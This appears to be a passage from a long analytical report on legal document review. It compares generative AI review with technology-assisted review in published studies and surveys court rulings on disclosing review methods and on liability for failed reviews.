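The Redgrave team's test on the closed case was better. After revising the prompt, they ran aiR on 1,600 emails and other documents, using a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two attorneys who had led the original review then coded all 1,600 between them.

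| aiR's label | Documents | Actually responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not responsive | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

If the party produced only the documents labeled responsive, it would have 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. Adding the borderline documents would raise recall to 96.2% but lower precision to 58.4%. A TAR classifier gives every document its own score, so a party can set the cut-off anywhere between two such points. With aiR, it has to choose one or the other, or find another way to sort the borderline group. If people had read the 368 borderline documents and coded them correctly, the review would have reached 96% recall and 86% precision. Foster's plan in *Gormsen*, which used CAL on the borderline documents, had a similar aim.

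These good results came under favorable conditions. About 35% of the sample was responsive, and the attorneys who set the standard had also settled the disagreements while the team was revising the prompt, so the prompt already reflected their views. aiR was less reliable at sorting the same documents into ten legal issues. Its decisions conflicted with the original reviewers' on 380 documents, and the attorneys agreed entirely with aiR on 44% of those and entirely with the reviewers on 33%.

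### The Redgrave study

None of these tests compared generative AI with TAR. In June 2026, Keeling, Mangum and two other colleagues made that comparison in a Redgrave working paper, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*. They used the 45,004 documents from the Mallinckrodt opioid archive mentioned earlier. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that, to be responsive, a document had to contain evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, and that discussing opioids or sales was not enough.

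In one review, a lawyer wrote prompts for aiR, whose labels were final. In the other, a managed review, 24 people from the review company Cimplifi spent seven business days coding documents selected by Relativity's active learning software. They did not know they were part of a study. A subject-matter expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results, and found 73 responsive. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

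| | aiR | Managed review with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled documents marked responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Of those, responsive according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% (78–94%) | 64.4% (52–75%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (23–35%) | 39.2% (30–48%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Across the whole collection, aiR would have missed about 400 responsive documents, compared with about 1,200 for the managed review, but it would have wrongly marked about 7,200 documents as responsive, compared with 3,300. For each additional responsive document it found, it wrongly marked about five more. Keeling acknowledges the lower precision and argues that in many high-stakes cases the extra documents are worth accepting.

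He also describes the marked documents as candidates for human review, and reviewing them would reduce the savings. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a "98% Reduction in Review Hours," from 1,123 to 18, but that holds only if nobody reads the roughly 10,000 documents that aiR would mark. At the managed team's pace of about 30 to 40 documents an hour, reading them would take another 250 to 330 hours. The saving would still be around 70% or more.

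Relativity calls the study independent, but the participants had interests in the result. Relativity sells both tools but seems to favor aiR, since Relativity (2026) announced in September that its whole platform would take that name. Redgrave LLP uses generative AI review for its clients. Cimplifi sells reviews that combine people and AI, and its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the managed review as a "baseline" to which the company adds quality control in real cases. A client paying for a full review might therefore have got better than 64% recall.

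### A perfect score for a 64% review

The managed team's own quality check estimated its recall at 100%. In *Gen AI TAR*, a close reading of the working paper, the legal technology analyst Neil Cameron explains that the team had used the standard method of sampling the documents it set aside. Such a check misses the reviewers' own mistakes.

Data that Redgrave later shared with Cormack and Grossman show where the loss occurred. The active learning software selected 34,409 documents for the reviewers, including about 97% of those the expert considered responsive. The reviewers recognized about 66% of the responsive documents they were given, so the process as a whole found about 64% (97% × 66%). Only about 3% of the responsive documents were among the 10,595 the software left out, so a sample from that group could easily have contained few or none.

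Cameron adds that the reviewers' wrong rejections went back into the software as training examples. This is a danger in active learning, because the software may then rank similar documents lower. It probably reduced recall only slightly here, since the reviewers ended up reading three-quarters of the collection, but the software therefore saved them only a quarter of the reading. Cameron calls the episode "validation theatre" but accepts the working paper's point that the 64% reflects this team and setup rather than active learning in general.

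### When the expert saw the AI's reasons

After finishing his blind coding, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had coded not responsive but aiR had marked responsive. This time he could read aiR's reasons and citations. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline.

Keeling presents this as a benefit of combining people and AI, because the expert found responsive documents he had missed. But Cameron concludes that the expert's blind coding, the standard used to measure aiR, may have been no more complete than aiR's. If the ten changes were correct, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Measured against his blind coding, aiR had also missed 12%.

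The study can't show whether the changes were correct, because no second expert checked them. Nobody used aiR's reasoning to challenge the expert's coding of the 73 documents he had marked responsive, either. Cameron suspects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The expert does not seem to have deferred blindly, since he kept 135 of his 151 decisions, but he may have been wrong to change some of the other 16.

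Reviewers can also change their decisions on a second look without any help from AI. Roger Christman, the Virginia archivist, contradicted himself on hundreds of emails when he coded them again. If the Redgrave expert had also re-read some documents without aiR's reasons, the study could have separated the effect of the reasons from ordinary inconsistency. Cameron proposes challenging the expert's decisions in both directions and having an independent expert judge the changes.

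The study's main figures rightly use the blind coding. Counting the ten changes from the second look would raise aiR's recall to 74 of 83, or 89%, but that look covered only documents aiR had marked relevant, so its recall could only go up. TREC's appeals had a similar bias.

### Cormack and Grossman's re-analysis

Keeling, Mangum and colleagues wrote in *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*, an article about the study, that the question for generative AI is whether it can outperform TAR. Their answer, as the title indicates, was that it can. Cormack and Grossman disputed this in October 2026, after re-analyzing the data.

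Cormack and Grossman mainly object that the study compared an unfiltered review by aiR with a filtered one by the managed team. Redgrave's data include a first-pass decision on all 45,004 documents, because the reviewers later coded the ones that the software had left out. Cormack and Grossman could therefore calculate recall with and without the filter for each tool.

| Who makes the final decision | aiR | Relativity's active learning |
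|---|---|---|
| First-pass reviewers (filtered) | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software (unfiltered) | 88% | 97.2% |

Active learning has higher recall than aiR in each row when both tools are judged the same way. The published comparison, which gave 88% for aiR and 64% for active learning, judged them differently.

However, reaching 97.2% is not a practical alternative, because a party would have to produce all 34,409 documents that the software selected, and only about 9% of them would be responsive. Cormack and Grossman concede that using Relativity's active learning this way would probably be disproportionate.

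S-CAL, which is designed for unfiltered use, is a more realistic comparison for aiR. Cormack and Grossman trained it on 2,000 of the first-pass decisions, leaving out the expert's 1,000 documents, and repeated the trial 20 times. S-CAL's average results were within sampling error of aiR's, whether or not aiR's borderline documents counted as responsive. S-CAL also ranks the whole collection, so a party can choose other cut-offs and exceed 90% recall, while aiR offers only two usable settings.

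They also measured each method's overlap with the expert. F1, which combines recall and precision, follows directly from it.

| Compared with the expert | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| aiR, without borderline documents | 0.421 | 0.59 |
| S-CAL, where it estimated recall and precision to be equal | 0.361 | 0.53 |
| First-pass reviewers | 0.322 | 0.49 |
| aiR, with borderline documents | 0.275 | 0.43 |

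S-CAL's decisions matched the expert's slightly more closely than did those of the reviewers who had trained it, perhaps because a classifier smooths out some of their scattered mistakes. The decisions from aiR's stricter setting matched his most closely. The sample contained only 73 responsive documents, so the gap between aiR and S-CAL could be due to chance. The data are therefore consistent with Cormack and Grossman's conclusion that the two performed about equally well, but they do not show that S-CAL was better.

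Some of the differences may arise because the first-pass reviewers, the lawyer who wrote the prompts and the expert each had their own idea of what counted as responsive. If the lawyer read the rules more like the expert than the reviewers did, aiR would score higher for that reason alone. The reviewers' overlap with the expert was also not unusually low. Cormack and Grossman list earlier comparisons between professional reviewers in which overlap ranged from 0.16 to 0.35.

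Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL, so they have a stake in the result too. They also ran the program after the Redgrave figures were public. However, they adapted it from software they had released openly for TREC years earlier, so others can check the method. They thank Redgrave for sharing its data, but the prompts remain confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the aiR half of the study. Jeremy Pickens, who worked on the 2024 GPT-4 study, took a less partisan view in a panel discussion reported by his current employer, Elevate (2026). He argued that how people sample and measure a review matters more than which tool they use.

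### What one archive can't settle

Cormack and Grossman list several limits of the study. It covers one set of documents, one team of reviewers and one attempt at writing prompts. The 45,004 documents are not a random selection from Mallinckrodt's 1.4 million. The opioid litigation was also heavily publicized, so a language model may have been trained on a good deal of text about it, and the results may not carry over to an obscure commercial dispute.

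The two sides also disagree about whether low richness reduced precision. The Redgrave authors suggested that it did, because only 7.3% of the documents were responsive and they had aimed for 20% to 25%. Cormack and Grossman found no evidence for this in the study, and pointed out that the TREC teams had reached high precision with richness below 2%. The arithmetic supports the Redgrave authors if aiR's error rates stay the same as richness changes. aiR marked 88% of the responsive documents in the sample and about 17% of the others. Those rates would give 56% precision at 20% richness, but only 5% at 1% richness. As Cormack and Grossman note, the same reasoning predicts worse results on the full archive if its richness is lower.

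The cost comparison is also incomplete. At the managed team's pace, S-CAL's 2,000 decisions would take 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 hours for aiR's prompts, though contract reviewers usually charge less per hour than the lawyer who writes a prompt. S-CAL then runs in seconds on an ordinary computer. Relativity includes some aiR use in its subscriptions and charges for the rest, but it declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much it includes or what the extra use costs. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey puts GenAI review answers in lower per-document price bands than attorney review* (Robinson, 2026) reports that 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both kinds of review put generative AI in the cheaper band. The survey had only 47 responses, and a lower price than attorney review does not show that aiR costs less than S-CAL.

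## What must a party disclose about its review?

Cormack and Grossman could re-analyze the Mallinckrodt reviews because Redgrave gave them its data. A requesting party in a lawsuit usually receives little beyond the responsive documents. No federal rule lists what a party must disclose about how it searched, so what it must disclose depends mostly on the ESI protocol, an agreement or order on how the parties will search for and produce electronic documents. If the protocol is vague or missing, disclosure depends on the judge.

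### What a requesting party can ask for

| Item | What the other side could check | Usual objection |
|---|---|---|
| The tool and its role | Whether software rejects documents that nobody reads | Few parties object |
| Search terms and how many documents each finds | Whether keywords removed responsive documents too early | Long arguments over each term |
| Training documents | Whether the reviewers understood the requests | Exposes irrelevant files and lawyers' thinking |
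| Prompts | Whether the model's instructions match the requests | Lawyers wrote them for the case |
| Cut-off or stopping rule | Whether the review ended too soon | The party may need to change it |
| Sample results | Estimated recall and precision | Any figure can start a dispute |
| The sampled documents | Whether the party coded its own sample fairly | Exposes irrelevant files |

Lawyers often object that this material is work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, which the other side normally can't obtain. They argue that how they chose and coded training documents would show how they see the case. Clients worry more about exposing confidential files that have nothing to do with the case. Arguing over disclosure also costs both sides money without helping to decide who should win. Courts call a demand for information about the other side's search "discovery on discovery,"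 and they generally dislike it.

These objections are much stronger for some items than for others. A prompt may contain the lawyer's own account of the case, whereas disclosing the number of responsive documents in a sample reveals no confidential file and very little of the lawyer's thinking.

### Training documents

MSL had volunteered its training documents in *Da Silva Moore*. In *In re Biomet*, a 2013 case about hip implants, the plaintiffs sought similar information, but Biomet did not want to give it. Biomet had narrowed its files with keywords and then used TAR on what remained. The court allowed this method and later refused to make Biomet identify its training documents. The judge reasoned that the plaintiffs already had the responsive ones and had no right to the others. But he warned that an unexplained refusal to cooperate could make a court wonder what a party was hiding.

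Other judges have ordered limited disclosure. In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), the plaintiffs objected to how the city was coding documents to train its software. The court noted that judges disagreed about how much a party must reveal about TAR, and ordered the city to hand over a sample of 300 non-privileged documents.

Nine years after *Winfield*, both sides relied on it in *FTC v. Uber*, which eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) quotes at length. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had calculated that Uber would produce only about 72,000 documents from its employees' files and called this "shockingly low." Uber put the figure closer to 156,000. Uber's reviewers were marking about 10% of documents responsive. Uber attributed that rate to broad search terms, while the FTC thought the reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly.

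Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data." On July 2, 2026, he ordered Uber to produce 300 random non-privileged documents that its reviewers had coded as not responsive in the first training set. He rejected the work-product objection, reasoning that if coding a document as not responsive made it work product, coding it as responsive would too, and no party would ever have to produce anything. But he refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% because production was due in 11 days.

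The FTC can estimate how many responsive documents the reviewers missed by sampling 300 of the training documents they rejected. Suppose that reviewers marked 100 of every 1,000 training documents responsive, and the FTC finds 10 responsive documents in its sample. That suggests the reviewers missed about 30 among the 900 they rejected, and so recognized 100 of 130, or 77%, with a confidence interval of roughly 65% to 87%. If the FTC finds none, the rule of three suggests that they recognized about 92% or more. This check covers the reviewers' mistakes, which an elusion test of unread documents misses, but not the software's. The FTC also has its own reasons to read the requests broadly.

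### Changing the method partway through

Courts have been least sympathetic to parties that agreed on one method and then adopted another on their own. In *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), the Nevada case mentioned earlier, the insurer Progressive began reading the documents that matched its keywords, then decided that this cost too much and applied TAR to them. The court refused to approve the switch and ordered Progressive to produce all the matching documents without reading them first, except those caught by a privilege filter. Progressive could take back any privileged documents the filter missed, but could no longer withhold irrelevant ones.

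*In re Valsartan* (2020), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, describes a longer dispute of the same kind. Patients alleged that Teva and other companies had sold blood pressure medicine contaminated with cancer-causing chemicals. The ESI protocol of June 2019 required the parties to cooperate on TAR before using it to narrow the documents for review. They then spent about a year negotiating keywords. Teva had been consulting TAR specialists since at least November 2019, but told the plaintiffs only that it was still evaluating the technology. On July 1, 2020, two weeks before its first production was due, Teva announced that it was using a form of continuous active learning and might leave some documents unread.

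The plaintiffs said they would never have accepted such narrow keywords if they had known that software would narrow the results again. The two sides nearly agreed on a TAR protocol that summer, but Teva refused to put it in a court order or to let the plaintiffs inspect 5,000 documents that the software had rejected. Teva said it would read everything instead, but then tested its software privately and returned to court in October.

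Teva's reviewers had read 15,000 randomly chosen rejected documents and found 109 responsive, an elusion rate of 0.73%. Its consultant, Maura Grossman, supported the request to stop there. At that rate, Teva would have missed about 1,900 responsive documents among the 260,375 it did not want to read. Whether that is a lot depends on how many it had found among the 164,028 it had already read. Recall would be about 89% if it had found 16,000, but only about 51% if it had found 2,000.

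Magistrate Judge Joel Schneider declined to decide whether the software worked, partly because testing Teva's claims would require discovery on discovery. He ruled that Teva should have raised TAR as soon as it could reasonably foresee using it, which was in the fall of 2019. He did not find bad faith, and he let Teva use TAR, but only under the protocol negotiated that summer, including both terms Teva had refused. The plaintiffs could choose which 5,000 rejected documents to inspect. Choosing the documents is a good way to find a category that the software has misclassified, but it can't give an unbiased estimate of elusion because the documents aren't a random sample.

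Schneider's opinion includes broad statements about transparency, among them a line from *Progressive* that TAR requires "an unprecedented degree" of it. But both courts were enforcing agreements, and Schneider expressly left open whether a party may adopt TAR on its own when no court order provides otherwise.

### Recall figures and a second reading

One of the most detailed sets of disclosure terms comes from lawsuits in which passengers alleged sexual assault during Uber rides. The two sides could not agree on a protocol, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) settled it clause by clause. Uber planned to use continuous active learning, and the court agreed with its expert, Grossman, that the plaintiffs' plan for joint training was therefore unnecessary. On checking the results it mostly sided with the plaintiffs:

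- Uber could pause its review once consecutive batches of the highest-ranked unread documents, at least 1,000 in all, were no more than 10% responsive.
- It then had to disclose estimated recall and richness, along with the counts behind them.
- The plaintiffs' reviewers could code all the non-privileged documents in the validation sample themselves, without seeing how Uber had coded them. The parties would log and discuss any disagreements.
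- Uber had to disclose its search terms and how many documents each found, and test the whole process from the original collection onward.

The plaintiffs had proposed that the parties discuss further searching if recall fell below 80%. The court kept this but added that an estimate below 70% would not necessarily mean the review was inadequate, and that one between 70% and 80% would not necessarily mean it was adequate. Adequacy would depend on the number and nature of the missed documents. Uber had also wanted Sedona Principle 6 written into the protocol, but the court refused.

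The blind second reading is the most useful of these terms because it let the plaintiffs check the coding behind the recall figure without seeing all of Uber's rejected files. If a party discloses only the figure, its opponent has to trust that coding. Uber objected that the second reading gave the plaintiffs too much say in its search, but the court found it a reasonable way to support the certification that Rule 26(g) requires.

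The same court ruled on another disputed protocol that month, in litigation over social media addiction among young people. EDRM's *4 things you never wanted to hear* (2024) quotes the court's warning that a protocol "must be specific or it doesn't mean anything."

In July 2026, District Judge John Bates in Washington, D.C. went further in a case about kickbacks in the administration of class action settlements. According to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026), he allowed TAR only under a protocol agreed in advance. The defendants argued that Rule 26(g) contains no specific duty to validate. Bates replied that without some validation "discovery would be a black box." He required validation for keyword searches too, but he required prior agreement only for TAR, which lets a requesting party obstruct its use by refusing reasonable terms.

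### Three demands in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

This dispute arose over generative AI in an antitrust case brought by subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service. The ESI protocol, which Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) dates to 2023, required a party to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out unresponsive documents. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and said it would run Relativity's aiR on the documents the strings found. When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn explained that there was no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category of aiR's results. The search strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

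The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the keyword stage, make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of the 19 chosen employees, and order LinkedIn to disclose how well aiR was performing. She denied all three requests in an order signed on June 30.

On the keywords, Beeler followed *Biomet* and *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), which had allowed parties to narrow their files with keyword searches before using TAR. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her as saying that the plaintiffs' concern "might be warranted" if they had shown that the search strings were too narrow. They had objected only to using search strings at all. She ordered the two sides to discuss the strings and let the plaintiffs return to court if they could not agree.

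She found that running aiR on everything would have been disproportionate. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and LinkedIn would have had to pay for processing, hosting and human review of several terabytes. A language model may make it cheaper to read documents, but a party still has to pay these other costs.

The third demand was more specific than most accounts of the case make it sound. Favro's *"Search, Forward" with AI* reproduces it. The plaintiffs wanted recall, precision and elusion with confidence intervals, estimated richness and the sample size. They also asked whether "borderline" documents counted as relevant, whether the people coding the sample could see aiR's predictions, and what happened to documents that aiR could not process. These were good questions. In Redgrave's test on 1,600 documents, for example, both recall and precision depended heavily on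 whether the borderline ones counted.

Beeler gave two reasons for refusing. First, LinkedIn had already done more than the protocol required, since she considered aiR "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and LinkedIn had disclosed its use. Second, the plaintiffs had to show a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production to get discovery on discovery. They had pointed only to the 204,444 documents, and that number alone was not enough.

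In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck and Holz (2026) call *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. They note that neither the plaintiffs nor the judge questioned this part of LinkedIn's plan. Judge Beeler therefore did not have to decide whether a language model should make those decisions, or how accurate it must be. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, point out that she never said she was approving this use. A party can cite *Schulte* to show that a court allowed such a review, but it is weak support for the quality of any particular one.

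### What the parties in *James v. Cerebras* agreed to share

A week later, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman of the same court signed a protocol that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* had agreed to. It gave a requesting party much of what the *Schulte* plaintiffs had wanted. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the terms for a party that uses AI to decide what is responsive. The party must identify the model and its version, explain any filtering beforehand, and say which types of file the AI can't handle and how people will review them. It must also disclose every prompt and send any later change, marked up against the old version, within three business days.

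The protocol also requires a random sample of the documents that the AI excludes, large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, or about 2,400 documents. The parties expect elusion of no more than 3%, but a limit on elusion alone means little when richness is low. According to Minerva26, a party that applies both keywords and AI must also let the other side sample what the combination excluded, so that the sample can include documents the AI never processed.

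eDiscovery Today was surprised that the parties agreed to share their prompts, and didn't see why they had not treated them as work product. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, note that courts generally protect the written protocols that lawyers prepare for human reviewers, but that it remains to be seen whether they will protect prompts in the same way. The same question hangs over the reasons that aiR writes for each decision, which no lawyer drafted.

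Hixson's answer to Uber doesn't settle this, because training documents are a client's existing files, while a lawyer writes a prompt for the lawsuit. But the prompt's definition of responsiveness controls what the requesting party receives, and if it is too narrow, the mistake affects every document. A party could disclose that definition and withhold the lawyer's notes about people and events. This would reveal little more than a careful written response to the document requests should.

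Judge Beeler treated generative AI as TAR, while the Cerebras protocol, which Judge Illman signed, gives it separate rules. The two cases differ mainly in what the parties had negotiated. Both sides wanted the Cerebras protocol, so Illman did not have to decide what either could demand. Minerva26 therefore overstates the conflict when it describes a split between the two judges.

### Must the requesting party find the fault first?

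Supporters of the specific-deficiency rule argue that it keeps lawsuits focused on the underlying dispute. Without it, they say, a party could challenge every search and run up costs until the other side gave in. Toal and colleagues add that courts have long required a showing of a specific deficiency, whatever the review method. Parties that review documents by hand don't normally have to report an error rate. In *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026) interpret the restraint in *Schulte* as a sign of confidence in a workflow with quality checks throughout.

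The main problem, as ComplexDiscovery points out, is that only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion. The requesting party can look for missing replies, employees who seem to have too few documents, or documents that turned up elsewhere. This sometimes works, as when O2COOL found gaps by asking for further searches and when documents from another case revealed one in *BCBSM v. Walgreen*. But a production that lacks a third of the responsive documents may still contain thousands of relevant emails on every topic, with nothing obviously missing. Even the managed team in the Redgrave study failed to notice a gap of that size in its own review, so an opponent could hardly be expected to notice one.

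A party's confidence in its workflow is also a poor reason to withhold the figures, because the question is whether that confidence is justified. The comparison with manual review is a fairer argument, but courts could also respond to it by requiring tests of every method, as the 2024 Uber order did for search terms.

Cost is the best argument for the rule, but it is a stronger argument against some kinds of disclosure than others. Inspecting thousands of rejected documents, or questioning reviewers about their decisions, is expensive and exposes irrelevant files. Reporting the sample size, which documents the sample covered and how many were responsive takes perhaps a page, and a careful party already has those numbers. It would make sense to require that page from every party, and to order disclosure of documents or prompts only when there is some evidence of a problem. Parties would still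 argue over the numbers, as the plaintiff in *Lawson* did at 85% recall, but a judge can require the numbers and still refuse to order further searching.

*FTC v. Uber*, decided two days after Beeler signed her order, shows how little evidence a judge may need to order a sample. The FTC hadn't proved a deficiency either. It had a low rate of responsive documents, which each side explained differently, and Hixson ordered the sample to find out who was right. That rate bore on whether reviewers were coding too narrowly, whereas the 204,444 documents in *Schulte* were only the files that matched the search strings. But the *Schulte* plaintiffs were asking mostly for numbers, while the FTC got 300 documents.

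### Negotiating early and keeping records

Both parties therefore do best to settle disclosure before the review starts. The requesting party can still offer something in exchange then, such as narrower keywords, and the producing party can limit who sees the figures and how they may be used. Lawyers can draw on The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023), which has appendices on validating both keyword filters and the review itself, with disclosures for each. A protocol that mentions only "TAR" may govern a tool that its drafters had not considered, as LinkedIn's did.

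Disclosing a method promptly also helps a producing party later. Peck and Holz think LinkedIn's openness about aiR supported its position, although its first disclosure was compulsory. Teva's vague remark in November 2019 that it was evaluating TAR weakened its position.

A party should keep more records than it expects to share. For generative AI review, these are each version of the prompt, the model used, the documents sampled at each stage, who coded them, whether the coders could see the model's answer, and any failed tests. A party that kept only its final prompt could not comply with the Cerebras terms. Berman and colleagues advise labeling prompts as work product and being careful about describing them in court, since a party that relies on its prompts to defend a review may lose the right to withhold them.

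LinkedIn may never have to show its sample results to the plaintiffs, but its lawyers must still certify under Rule 26(g) that they made a reasonable inquiry. If nobody has read most of the 204,444 documents, those results are much of the evidence that the inquiry was reasonable.

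## Who is liable when AI-assisted legal work fails?

The lawyer who signs a discovery response is responsible for it, whether contract reviewers, a classifier or a language model read the documents. When a review fails, the lawyer, the client, the opponent or occasionally the vendor may bear the consequences, depending on what went wrong and what someone can prove.

| Route | Who pays | What someone must prove |
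|---|---|---|
| Rule 26(g) signature | The signer, the client or both | The signer made no reasonable inquiry and had no substantial justification |
| Rule 37(a), fees for a motion to compel | The losing party, the lawyer who advised it, or both | The motion succeeded; the loser must then show an excuse |
| Rule 37(b), disobeying an order | The party, its lawyer or both | A court order and a failure to follow it; usually bad faith for the harshest sanctions |
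| Loss of privilege | The client | The client must show that it took reasonable care |
| Malpractice | The lawyer or firm | Carelessness that left the client worse off |
| Professional discipline | The lawyer | A breach of the conduct rules, with or without any loss |
| Contract claim | The vendor | A broken promise and a loss that the contract lets the customer recover |

### The signature and the court order

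Under Rule 26(g), a court must sanction a lawyer who certifies a discovery response without a reasonable inquiry and without substantial justification. The sanction can include the expenses that the violation caused. The test is objective, so an honest belief that a poor search was adequate is no defense. But the rule is about the inquiry rather than its results, and a sensible process can still miss a third of the responsive documents.

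Bauer writes that the usual remedy for an inadequate production is a motion to compel, which asks the court to order the other side to produce more. Courts generally reserve sanctions for lawyers who missed the obvious, disclosed relevant information late or obstructed access to it.

One whistleblower's lawsuit shows how much error a court may tolerate. Sidley reports that the defendants checked their vendor's work and found that the review had missed about 47,000 documents, partly because of typing errors in the search terms. The special master found several mistakes but did not make the defendants start again. A responding party "is not required to achieve perfection," according to the ruling quoted in Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*.

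Rule 37(b) is harsher, but it applies only after a party has disobeyed a discovery order. A federal court in Michigan describes sanctions ranging from adverse findings of fact to dismissal or default judgment in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Order to Show Cause* (2026). A court can also hold the party in contempt. Separately, it must normally make the party, its lawyer or both pay the expenses the disobedience caused.

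### *BCBSM v. Walgreen*

The clearest example of liability for a failed TAR review comes from a lawsuit by a group of Blue Cross health insurers against the pharmacy chain Walgreens. The Northern District of Illinois summarized their allegations in *BCBSM, Inc. v. Walgreen Co.* (2025), a ruling on a different dispute in the case. The insurers say Walgreens gave members of its savings club lower prices on some drugs but left those prices out of the "usual and customary" prices it reported for reimbursement, causing them to overpay.

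*Court Applies Rule 37(a)(5)(A) Fee-Shifting for Discovery Deficiencies* (Boehning and Toal, 2026) describes how the insurers' production failed. The insurers hired a vendor, began training a TAR model in October 2021 and applied it to nearly three million documents. People then reviewed just over 103,000 of them. In August 2022, the insurers told the court that their productions were substantially complete and that they had taken "exceptional care." They had produced fewer than 18,000 documents, about 621 for each insurer.

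Walgreens had an unusual way to check this, because some of the same insurers had produced about 140,000 responsive documents in a related lawsuit against CVS, another pharmacy chain. In November 2022, Walgreens identified specific documents from that case that it had never received. The insurers conceded that their software had scored these below its cut-off, which was 64 points according to eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions Due to Flawed TAR Approach Leads to Sanctions*. They adjusted the model to mark more documents as responsive. By March 2023 they had produced over 280,000 more and declared substantial completion again.

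Walgreens filed a motion to compel in December 2022, and in May 2023 the magistrate judge appointed Maura Grossman as special master to investigate. She began with a diagnostic test. eDiscovery Today's *Preliminary Diagnostic Protocol Devised by Special Master to Assess Plaintiff Productions* (2023) explains that the insurers had to complete the protocol and Grossman would do the calculations. The test used the insurers' own decisions about which documents were responsive, so they could not blame a bad result on Walgreens' reading of the requests.

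Grossman found a "huge discrepancy" between the number of responsive documents the insurers had expected and the number they produced. She also questioned why they had significantly narrowed their criteria for responsiveness partway through. The insurers admitted changing their coding formulas and called some of the unproduced documents "material misses."

Narrowing the criteria for responsiveness can hide a failure, because missed documents that don't meet the new criteria no longer count against recall. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 responsive documents and a review finds 6,000, so recall is 60%. If narrower criteria exclude 3,000 of the missed documents and none of the found ones, recall rises to 6,000 out of 7,000, or 86%, even though the other side has received no additional documents.

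The remediation, which began in January 2024, therefore returned to the original definition. Walgreens' lawyers applied that definition to code samples of the insurers' documents, and the insurers retrained their model on those decisions alone. The insurers had to produce every responsive document the model found, except privileged ones. According to eDiscovery Today's *Remediation Protocol* (2024), the order also covered thirteen more custodians. By February 2025 the process had yielded another 77,003 responsive documents, mostly from custodians whose files the insurers already had when they declared their productions complete.

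The three rounds came to about 375,000 documents. If all of them were responsive, the insurers had found less than 5% of that total when they first declared substantial completion and about 79% the second time, a share many parties would accept. There may be more to find. Wood (2026) reports in *Late Emails Undercut BCBS Pricing Suit, Walgreens Says* that in July 2026 Walgreens asked for new sanctions against one of the insurers and its subsidiary, alleging that they had failed to produce key emails.

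### Why the insurers paid, and why they paid so little

Walgreens asked for about $4.1 million in remediation costs or, failing that, its expenses for the motion to compel. The insurers asked for $3.0 million from Walgreens, accusing it of marking too many documents responsive during the remediation. In September 2025, Chief Judge Virginia Kendall rejected the insurers' request and awarded Walgreens only its expenses for the motion.

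That award didn't require bad faith, because under Rule 37(a)(5)(A) whoever loses a motion to compel normally pays what the winner spent on it. There are three exceptions: the winner filed before trying to settle the dispute, the loser's position was substantially justified, or an award would be unjust for some other reason. The insurers' 35-page brief did not address the rule, so they forfeited any argument that an exception applied.

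Kendall went through the exceptions anyway. She noted that the first production contained less than 10% of the responsive documents the insurers expected to find. The insurers had also made "simple math errors" and had not manually reviewed more than 500,000 documents they excluded from the TAR process. These failures were enough to show that the insurers' position was not substantially justified, whatever their intentions.

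The Northern District of Illinois' fee order in *BCBSM, Inc. v. Walgreen Co.* (2026) shows how narrow the rule is. By the time of the order, Walgreens' bill had grown to $4.46 million.

| Walgreens' costs | Requested | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the gaps and negotiating before the motion | $177,000 | $177,000 |
| Preparing the motion to compel | $191,000 | $191,000 |
| Lawyers' work with the special master and on the repair | $2,394,000 | $0 |
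| Preparing the motion for sanctions | $743,000 | $3,000 |
| Outside vendors and experts | $865,000 | $0 |
| Walgreens' share of the special master's pay | $93,000 | $22,000 |
| Total | $4,463,000 | $393,000 |

Rule 37(a) covers expenses incurred "in making the motion," and most of Walgreens' spending came afterward. Kendall ordered the insurers and their counsel to pay the $393,000.

Boehning and Toal rightly conclude that negligence can bring substantial liability even without bad faith, but the award was small compared with the damage. Kendall wrote that the insurers would have little reason to change if they did not bear the costs of their deficient productions, yet Walgreens recovered only 9% of what it asked for. Having to redo the work was probably the larger penalty for the insurers, judging by the $3.0 million they claimed for their own costs and fees. Walgreens had unsuccessfully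 invoked Rule 26(g), which applies to all the expenses a violation causes, so an award under it could have covered more.

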